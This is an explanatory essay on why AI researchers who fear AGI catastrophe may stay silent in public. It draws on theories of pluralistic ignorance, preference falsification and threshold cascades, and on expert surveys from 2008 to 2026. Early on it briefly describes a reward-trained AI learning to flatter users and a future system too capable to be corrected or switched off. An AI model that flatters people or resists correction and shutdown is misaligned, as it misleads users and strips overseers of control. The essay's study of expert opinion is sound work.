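# Why AI researchers who worry about AGI often stay silent in public, and what their silence does to discussion of the risk

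## What it means to worry in private and stay silent in public

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence think it could cause a catastrophe, or even kill everyone. People disagree about how many hold this view and how many keep it to themselves. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", as the Hindustan Times reported in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Skeptics reply that few researchers hide such worries, and that a scientist who holds back on a speculative question is doing the job properly.

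Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. Definitions differ. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition based on the ability to do jobs rather than on intellect. Two researchers who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore disagree only about what counts as AGI.

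Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training rewards outputs that score well on some measure, which only approximates what the developers want. A system rewarded for answers people like may learn to flatter them when it should correct them. This is a nuisance in a chatbot, but researchers who worry about AGI fear the same gap between measure and intent in a system that can plan, write software and act for long periods without supervision.

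Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a comparably severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual argument that AI poses such a risk is that someone will build AGI, alignment will fail, and the system will be too capable for people to correct or switch off. Some researchers doubt that present methods lead to AGI, some expect ordinary engineering to solve alignment, and some regard the whole argument as a distraction from harm that AI already does. The worry also comes in degrees. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% thinks it unlikely, but may still find that risk intolerable for something that people are building on purpose.

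### Three claims and four silences

People who complain of silence about AGI usually claim that many researchers are worried, that they conceal it, and that the concealment changes how seriously everyone else takes the risk. Each claim needs separate evidence. Many researchers could be worried and say so to anyone who asks, without concealing anything. A handful could be hiding a grave fear that most of their colleagues do not share. Even widespread concealment might matter little if voters and ministers form their views from films, the products they use or company executives. It might also lead people to take the risk more seriously, contrary to what critics expect, since a profession that raises alarms only on strong evidence may be more readily believed when it does.

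A researcher who answers questions about AGI risk frankly at dinner but never raises the subject in a talk or a paper is quiet without exactly hiding anything. A good part of the argument depends on whether this counts as concealment.

Four researchers who have never mentioned existential risk in public could have four different reasons. One might have read the arguments and found them weak. Another might have spent ten years making image models run faster and never seriously considered the question. A third might be very worried but expect that a warning from him would change nothing or would do harm, perhaps by advertising the technology's power to rivals or by using up his credibility before he has evidence. The fourth might be just as worried, and would speak out if she did not expect to lose her job, her funding or her colleagues' respect.

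The researchers look alike from the audience, but only the two who are worried have a belief to hide. Of those two, only the woman who fears for her job would speak if someone protected her from the consequences. The man who thinks a warning is useless would need a reason to expect that it might work. In real people these motives mix. Someone with a great deal to lose has a strong motive to believe that speaking would be pointless, and may sincerely give futility as the reason for a silence that began in fear.

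### Four ideas from the study of public opinion

Writers on this subject borrow several terms from social science. The terms have different meanings and imply different remedies, but writers often use them interchangeably.

In the 1920s, the American psychologist Floyd Allport coined the term pluralistic ignorance for a state in which many members of a group hold a view but each wrongly thinks the others do not. In an early case, Allport's student Daniel Katz found that most white members of college fraternities voted to exclude racial minorities, although they claimed in private not to object to admitting them. Much of the later evidence concerns drinking. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes a survey that asked students to pick the statement closest to their own attitude, then the one closest to the general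 attitude on campus. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves and fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive ones, but over 60% picked one of those two as the campus view.

Schroeder and Prentice then tested what happens when students learn that they misread each other. They randomly assigned first-year students at Princeton to one of two discussions about alcohol, one on the data showing this misreading and the other on making responsible decisions when alcohol is available. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed the misreading reported drinking significantly less. The result is suggestive rather than decisive, because it rests on self-reports from a subsample of the 452 participants. Still, where people are quiet because they misjudge their peers, publishing what the peers think may be enough to change behaviour. Showing pluralistic ignorance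 among AI researchers would require asking them both what they think and what they suppose their colleagues think, since a survey of their own worries alone can't show whether they misjudge each other.

Preference falsification needs no mistake about anyone. Timur Kuran, an economist, developed the idea to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everybody, their own leaders included. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, separates a person's private preference, the position he would take in a secret ballot, from the public preference that he conveys to others. He falsifies when the two differ. In Kuran's model the person adds up two things, which one can write as

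V = R(y) + N(y | x),

where x is the private preference and y the public one. R is what he gains in reputation from being known for y, and it grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side. N is the satisfaction of integrity, and it shrinks as y moves away from x. He misstates his view when the gain in reputation outweighs the loss of integrity. If the opposition starts to look bigger, that balance tips for a few people, whose defection makes it look bigger still, and a regime that seemed unshakeable can collapse after a trivial event. Those who privately supported the old order most strongly hold out longest, because pretending costs them most.

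Kuran's model fits researchers imperfectly. He assumes that each person ignores his own effect on the outcome because it is negligible, but a very famous scientist might reasonably think that his word alone would shift the debate. For simplicity, Kuran also assumes that everyone publicly backs one side or the other, so silence is not an option. A researcher who privately thinks the danger is close but tells a reporter it is remote has falsified his view, while one who declines the interview has at most let a false impression stand. The model also deals with preferences, whereas the chance of a catastrophe is a question of fact. Kuran later used a separate term, knowledge falsification, for misstating what one knows or believes to be true.

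Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German pollster, published her theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. She held that people fear isolation and constantly gauge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who sense that their view is gaining talk freely, while those who sense that it is losing go quiet. Their silence makes their side look weaker than it is, so more of its members fall silent. To measure people's willingness to speak, she asked whether they would join a conversation about a disputed topic with a stranger on a long train journey. The theory is well known, but when Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan pooled surveys on the question in 1997, they found only a weak link between how much support people perceived for their view and how willing they were to voice it.

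The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can champion without risking votes. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, and his colleagues named it after him, according to Lehman (2009), the centre's president. Possible policies on schooling, for instance, range from no government role to compulsory federal schools, and politicians can safely support only those within part of that range. On the Mackinac Center's account, politicians rarely move the window themselves; it shifts mostly as the wider society's values do. Writers on AI use the phrase more loosely, to mean whatever a respectable person can say without embarrassment. This blurs a useful distinction, because a researcher can think extinction is a live possibility and say so while every policy that might follow, such as a ban on building more capable systems,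 remains outside the window for legislators.

So people can falsify their preferences without pluralistic ignorance. Under a dictatorship, for example, everyone may know that their neighbours hate the regime too and still march in the parade. They would learn nothing new from a published survey. A survey would also do little for a researcher whose contract forbids her to speak, because the contract binds her whatever her colleagues believe.

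### Ten researchers and one changed number

It takes less silence than one might expect to hide a worried group, according to a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person.

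Suppose ten researchers are all worried, and each will say so publicly once a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one researcher at each. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first. That prompts the one with threshold 1, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

If the colleague who was waiting for one other person to speak waits for two instead, the thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The same researcher still speaks first, but one speaker is no longer enough to prompt anyone else, so the other nine stay silent. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6.

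In Granovetter's own example, a hundred people are in a square, and either all of them riot or one person breaks a window and nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, but he imagines newspapers describing the first as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone madman among solid citizens. An outsider looking at the ten researchers would make the same error and see one crank among nine calm experts.

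The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. In the first group of ten, F(0.1) is 0.2, so one speaker leads to two. In the altered group F(0.1) is 0.1, and one speaker leads to nobody.

A researcher's threshold, the number of others who must speak out before she will, depends on all her reasons for and against speaking, not just her opinion of the risk. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. Similarly, the researcher whose threshold rose from 1 to 2 may have taken on a mortgage while her view of AGI stayed the same. Granovetter therefore calls it "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". His warning also applies when all ten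 researchers speak, because nine of them do so only because others already have.

The same fragility means that a small addition can restart the process. Suppose an eleventh researcher with threshold 0 joins the altered group. Two people now speak at once, which brings out both colleagues with threshold 2, then those with thresholds 3 and 4, and eventually everyone. Real groups may be less fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such small changes, and so more predictable. In the department of ten, for example, a colleague with threshold 2 who spoke a little early would restart the process.

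Granovetter's model shows that hidden worry is possible, but we need evidence to establish whether it exists, because the model takes the thresholds as given and works out what follows. If one person speaks and nine stay silent, the nine may be worried and waiting for more people to speak, or they may not be worried at all and would never speak, however many others did.

### What each kind of evidence can show

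Hidden beliefs are hard to measure because the people who hold them have the most reason to avoid the question or shade their answers. Many researchers also have no settled estimate of the chance of catastrophe until they have to give one on a questionnaire, and the figure they give may depend on how the question is worded.

An anonymous survey is the closest equivalent to Kuran's secret ballot. It can show how many researchers in a large group say they are worried when their names aren't attached to their answers. It suffers from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who don't. This bias could run either way, because worried researchers may be more eager to answer or more wary of answering. A survey also can't establish concealment by itself, because that requires comparing people's answers with what they say under their own names, and anonymity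 normally prevents the comparison.

Interviews are better than surveys at uncovering motives. A patient interviewer can find out whether a researcher has rejected the argument for AGI risk or never heard it, which a survey answer of "low risk" doesn't show, and can ask a worried researcher why they stay quiet. But interview samples are small, and some people will agree with a stranger out of politeness, then change their minds by the evening. Others will guard their words because, even if the interview is confidential, the interviewer will know what they said.

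A resignation is one person's act, and its weight as evidence depends on what that person gives up. Coxon left before any of his equity (his shares in the company) had vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, which makes it harder to suppose that he was talking up its value. That suggests he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. A departing employee's account of colleagues' private fears is also second-hand, and the colleagues who disagreed with him, or who shared the fear and stayed, leave no comparable evidence of their views.

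Contracts are the strongest evidence, but also the narrowest. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a person promises not to criticise a company, proves that an obstacle to speech existed and may show the exact penalty for breaking it. It doesn't show whether the person who signed had a warning to give, because a contented employee and a terrified one can sign the same agreement.

An open letter shows what people will say in public, at least when others say it with them. An organiser who collects signatures privately and publishes them all at once spares everyone from going first. This draws in researchers who, in Granovetter's model, would otherwise wait for others to speak. It is much harder to tell why a researcher didn't sign. She may disagree, dislike one sentence, have an employer who would object, or never have been sent the letter. Those who did sign may agree on little beyond the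 short text.

The clearest evidence that a researcher is concealing worries would be different answers to the same question, asked once in confidence and once in public, with nothing changed except the audience. Researchers rarely agree to such a test. The nearest substitute is to see whether people say different things when their constraints suddenly lift, such as when a contract lapses or a job ends. This comparison is rough, because a person who has just left a company also has new colleagues, new listeners and sometimes a new reason to sound alarmed.

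## How AI researchers treated the danger of advanced AI up to 2016

Researchers have worried about machines escaping human control for as long as they have studied AI, and some of the field's founders published that worry under their own names. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015), quotes Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing. Turing argued that if machines could think, they would soon outstrip us, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described what is now called the alignment problem when he warned that anyone who starts a machine they can't stop had better have given it the right purpose.

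In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added an argument about speed. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

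Nobody in 1965 knew how to build such a machine, so a researcher could accept Good's argument and keep working on a draughts program.

### The funding collapses

Good's successors got into trouble for promising too much. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Governments funded research because of such predictions, then lost patience. British support for AI shrank after a critical review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, also made cuts around then. Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists two long slumps in funding and interest, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993, and several smaller ones. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, was still citing this history as a warning in 2013: "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades."

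To warn that AGI might take control, a researcher must first argue that machines will become extremely capable, and that claim had already embarrassed the field. In the 1990s, a researcher who gave this warning would have sounded to a funding agency much like one who was boasting about what AI would achieve.

Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, complained that concern for respectability had had "a stultifying effect on some AI researchers", according to a passage of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reproduced on Ciro Santilli's website. Nilsson heard colleagues say that AI had once been criticised for its flossiness and shouldn't risk its standing now that it had made solid progress. He thought this had pushed them towards "weak AI", meaning aids to human thought, and away from trying to mechanise human-level intelligence. Although he was complaining about lost ambition rather than suppressed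 fear, researchers who avoid discussing human-level AI are unlikely to discuss its dangers.

The slumps also gave researchers an honest reason not to worry, since two collapses in twenty years are decent evidence that human-level AI is hard to build. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, put a section called "What if we do succeed?" in the first edition of his textbook, which became the standard one. He told Quanta Magazine in *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that he did so because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much". He supposed that success had seemed too far away, so on his account most of his colleagues were not hiding any fear.

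Some researchers did feel that raising the subject could hurt their standing with colleagues. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. He prefaced this with "At the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", and added that he hoped he belonged to them. He published this even though the joke implies that he expected those circles to disapprove.

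### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, set up a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, with Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chairs. The members came from the centre of the profession and included Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They split into three groups, which considered the pace of progress and the loss of control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of email and phone calls, the panel met privately at Asilomar, in California, in February 2009. The co-chairs chose the site partly for its symbolism, since biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

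*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The panel saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted technical work on what an intelligence explosion would be. The panel's group on control suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". It also suggested shifting attention to shorter-term challenges.

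Horvitz and Selman gave almost none of those reasons in their interim report. They came closest when they remarked that AI scientists themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. They also gave no probabilities and didn't say how many people held each view. "Overall skepticism" could describe 25 people who all considered the danger remote, or 20 who did and 5 who were frightened.

At least one member saw things very differently. David McAllester, who according to Alexander chaired the panel's work on long-term control, talked to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that summer. Fortnow's *The Singularity* (2009) reports that McAllester was sure computers would eventually outthink humans and believed it could happen within a couple of decades. McAllester also told a Pittsburgh newspaper that machines able to design better versions of themselves would pose an "incredibly dangerous scenario".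 He spoke openly, but anyone who read only the interim report would not have known that he disagreed. This shows that a summary of expert opinion can hide a worried minority even when all its members speak freely.

The panel grew out of concern about what people outside the field were saying. "Technologists are replacing religion," Horvitz told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), comparing their ideas to the Rapture. He felt that computer scientists would eventually have to make a statement. His own view was less settled than the official one. In a radio interview that Alexander quotes, he admitted to "mixed feelings" about the singularity, when machines overtake people, and thought the stakes high enough to justify effort even if the chance was small. That view is compatible with a low estimate of the risk, but as a public message it would have been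 rather different from the official one.

### The subject returns, 2014–15

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that in 2008–09 the warnings "came from outside AI" and struck the panel as too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change in sentiment "among a good fraction of AI researchers". He attributed it mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work. For decades researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that some other system would supply the visual and audio input. Neural networks, which many had abandoned, could now do so, and companies were investing on a scale the field had never seen. If Selman was right, many researchers were changing their minds in response to evidence rather than admitting a fear they had long held.

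The most prominent warnings still came from outside AI research. In spring 2014 Russell published a newspaper article with three physicists who did not work on AI, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, we would not just promise to leave the lights on.

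Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* that summer. He argued that a machine far cleverer than people could cause disaster by achieving a badly chosen goal. Told to make paperclips, for example, it might devote the whole planet to making them. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Researchers who had learned to dread hype found this kind of warning especially unwelcome.

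In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tegmark had helped to found, brought AI researchers and others together in Puerto Rico, and an open letter followed. Russell drafted it and signed first, according to Quanta Magazine, and thousands more signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The letter called for research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and declared that "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." This wording was mild enough for researchers who feared extinction to sign alongside those who wanted fewer bugs in self-driving cars. The letter made it respectable to work on the problem, but it did not show how many signatories thought the problem was grave.

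Musk provided money for this research, and by the end of March about 300 groups had applied for it. Talk of powerful AI had once threatened researchers' grants, but concern about it could now win them one, so the number of applicants is a poor measure of how many believed in the danger.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Russell wrote at about this time that he was finding in conversation that senior people "who have never publicly evinced any concern before are privately thinking" that the field must take the issue very seriously. Russell was well placed to see this gap between private and public views, but he named nobody and gave no number, and people who knew his views may have emphasised their agreement when they talked to him.

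Other researchers dismissed the danger just as openly. Ng, by then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a rebuttal that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas people are already spending heavily to make AI more capable. According to the rebuttal, a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't answer Ng's practical point that it is hard to do useful safety work on a machine whose design nobody knows.

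By then, journalists routinely contrasted Musk and Hawking with "real" AI researchers, usually Ng and LeCun. Alexander wrote his list in May 2015 to counter this. He included only prestigious AI researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligent AI, or both. He listed Turing, Good and ten others, including Russell; McAllester; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward).

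The list refutes the claim that no serious researcher took the risk seriously. It can't show how common the view was, because Alexander went looking for people who held it. Not all ten were afraid, either. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace us and welcomed them as our heirs. Alexander worked from books, websites, talks and interviews, so everyone on his list had already spoken publicly. Their views were missing from the newspapers because reporters kept interviewing other people.

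Alexander doubted there was much of a controversy. Even LeCun, perhaps the most vocal skeptic, granted that people should think about an AI uprising and prepare precautions, though he considered it very unlikely and distant. Horvitz said on the radio that April that he and Bill Gates agreed the issues needed attention, although the press had cast him as the opponent of a worried Gates (Galef, 2015, *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*). Alexander thought the two camps differed mainly over when to start preparing.

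Shared support for a modest research programme made the disagreement sound smaller than it was. One person could endorse the programme because they thought a few bright people should look into a remote possibility, and another because they thought humanity's survival depended on those people's success. Alexander conceded that he saw little sign that most AI researchers with opinions understood the case for a sudden takeoff, in which a system improves too fast for anyone to respond. If he was right, some researchers were calm in public because they did not know the argument well.

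### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who had sat on the AAAI panel and now ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what experts thought by surveying them. In March 2016, AAAI sent his anonymous, one-question survey to 193 of its Fellows, a title for people with a long record of significant work. AI Impacts, a research group that began its own, larger surveys the same year, describes the survey in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni cited Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

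Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He reasoned that anything over 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted the 92.5% who chose more than 25 years or never as agreeing with him.

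Russell was one of the people Etzioni had counted. He had ticked "more than 25 years", which Etzioni took to mean that he saw no threat. Together with Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but reported the answers as if he had asked whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 2060 would tick the same box whether they look forward to it or think it will probably kill everyone. Etzioni's conclusion follows only if a threat more than 25 years away doesn't count as a threat, and they pointed out that by that logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

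The objection is decisive, because only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" gave an answer that rules out a threat from superintelligence, and even they might have worried about less capable AI. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That headline would also have overstated the result, because Fellows who thought superintelligence was likely but not inevitable had no better option to choose.

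Bostrom had asked about the danger in a survey he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller, which went to the 100 most cited AI researchers, among other groups. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people, and "bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. The two surveys had similar results on timing, according to a note on the exchange by Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute, but the two sides disagreed about what the numbers meant.

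Etzioni's own view was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, though not urgent. In his response to Dafoe and Russell that November, he defended his poll as unique data but did not answer their objection to its question. He did apologise for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Researchers who worry about AGI often suppose that their colleagues would admit hidden fears if they could speak anonymously, but this Fellow used anonymity to ridicule Bostrom.

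## What researchers say in anonymous surveys, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, AI Impacts began surveying researchers about how bad advanced AI might be as well as when it would arrive. Etzioni's poll that year had left out the first question. AI Impacts has since run three more rounds, and in every round the median answer (the middle one when all answers are ranked) was at least a 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction. These surveys are the strongest evidence that worry about AGI extends beyond a few outspoken people, but critics have disputed almost every step in how AI Impacts conducted them.

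### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes their design in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to every author it can reach from leading AI research venues, rather than picking experts. The first two rounds drew on two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added three conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000. AI Impacts offers payment, which was $50 per person in 2023, and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk.

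AI Impacts asks respondents about catastrophe twice. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", the group's term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI. Respondents estimate how likely its long-run effect on humanity is to be extremely good, good on balance, neutral, bad on balance or "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

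Since 2022, AI Impacts has also asked respondents a more pointed question, and by 2023 it was assigning three versions of that question at random. In the general version, respondents estimate the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the second, they estimate the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same catastrophe. The third adds a time limit, "within the next 100 years", to the general version.

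Only about a quarter of the respondents in 2023 answered the 100-year version because the rest had received one of the other two versions. Some readers mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped it. Grace reports that at least 95% of respondents answered each of the two types of question.

### Four rounds of answers

Grace and colleagues reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but 20% to an extremely good one and 25% to one that was good on balance, so the typical researcher was more hopeful than afraid. Grace and colleagues also asked about the intelligence explosion, on which the AAAI panel had reported "overall skepticism" seven years earlier. Skepticism was still the most common view in 2016, when half the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely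 to be broadly correct. But a summary that mentioned only the skeptics would have left out the 21% who put the odds at about even and the 29% who thought the argument likely to be correct.

| Round | Researchers | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has an even chance | Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes) |
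| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

The table gives the answers to the general version of the question where AI Impacts asked it. The estimate of danger barely changed for years, while the expected date moved closer. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%, and noted that Baobao Zhang and colleagues had found 2% with a similar but not identical question. In 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on which question they answered.

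AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across all three versions, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. Of those people, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

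The median estimate of the danger doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but this may overstate how much researchers' views changed. People asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers such as these, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of respondents change their minds. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, and the people who stopped replying may have differed from those who carried on. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them.

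In 2023, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, pointed out that survey answers like these do not match how calmly researchers talk in public. Engineers who thought a new bridge had a 5% chance of collapsing under full traffic would probably talk about that danger rather than minor details of the bridge. Researchers may be hiding what they think. But the mismatch could also be explained if the percentages mean less than they seem to, or if the people who replied were unusually worried. Some researchers might also sincerely believe their estimates but worry about other things day to day.

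### How much a 5% means

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a University College London (UCL) team that ran a rival survey, object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as experts with privileged access to the future and asks them to express their views as forecasts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that this hides how uncertain and varied those views are, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the survey's framing after the 2023 round.

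Framing can greatly change the answers researchers give, including in AI Impacts' own surveys. In the 2024 round, researchers who estimated when machines would be able to do every task gave an even chance by 2042, while those who estimated when every occupation could be automated gave an even chance by 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to defend, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it.

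The answers about catastrophe have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2023 the median was 10% for the question about losing control of AI and 5% for the general question, even though the general question includes every catastrophe that the narrower one covers. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the groups' answers are inconsistent with each other.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), whose work Grace discusses, found a more alarming result. They gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by almost six orders of magnitude. A change of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million. If researchers are like the people in that group, they might write "5%" when they just mean "very unlikely".

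Grace doubts this. She says that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those answers can't all mean "almost never". She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't, whereas you would expect more thought to correct a slip. These are good reasons not to read 5% as zero, but they don't show that the same people would answer 5% again if the question were worded differently, and Grace calls the answers rough estimates that may be unreliable.

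She also concedes that it's unclear what the respondents were imagining. The longer question covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in which people survive but no longer control their future, and some respondents commented on dangers other than extinction. Headlines in January 2024 nonetheless announced a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity, which is a stronger claim than the researchers made.

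Grace's main defence of the surveys is that people often assumed nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction, and the answers disprove that. This modest but important finding holds despite these objections, and it would hold even if every number were off by a factor of three.

### The nine in ten who did not reply

Non-response bias is a more serious problem, because better wording cannot fix it. Grace posted the 2023 results on a forum for effective altruists as *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). A commenter called lilly argued there that unconcerned researchers may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who did.

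Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let r be the share of invited researchers who reply, p the share of those who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and q the corresponding share among people who don't reply. The true share is then

s = rp + (1 − r)q.

In the 2024 round, about 10% of the researchers responded (r ≈ 0.1), and 51% of those gave 10% or more (p = 0.51). The true share, s, is therefore 0.051 + 0.9q, where q is the unknown share of nonrespondents who would have given 10% or more. The true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of them would have, to about 95%, if all of them would have. The survey cannot narrow this range without some assumption about the nonrespondents.

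Neither end of that range is at all likely. For the true share to be 5%, every researcher in the field who saw such a risk would have had to reply, along with hardly anyone else. It is more useful to ask what happens if worried researchers were k times as likely to reply as the others. In that case

s = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues (k = 2), the true share would be 34% rather than 51%. If they were five times as likely (k = 5), it would be 17%. For it to be 10%, they would need to have been more than nine times as likely to reply, with over half of them answering and only about one in twenty of their colleagues doing so. If they were instead only half as likely to reply, perhaps because they disliked the subject or were wary of the survey, the true share would be 68%.

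Grace gives several reasons to think that k is close to 1. The invitation is vague, so most people can't decide whether to take part based on the questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page. She calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%. But this calculation covers only people who began the survey, and the $50 payment gave them a reason to finish it whatever they thought of the questions.

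The best evidence that committed safety researchers didn't produce the AI Impacts survey's result comes from respondents who had hardly considered the matter. The survey asks how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little" in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. The people who declined the survey may still have been those who find all speculation about future AI a waste of time, and this test can't detect them.

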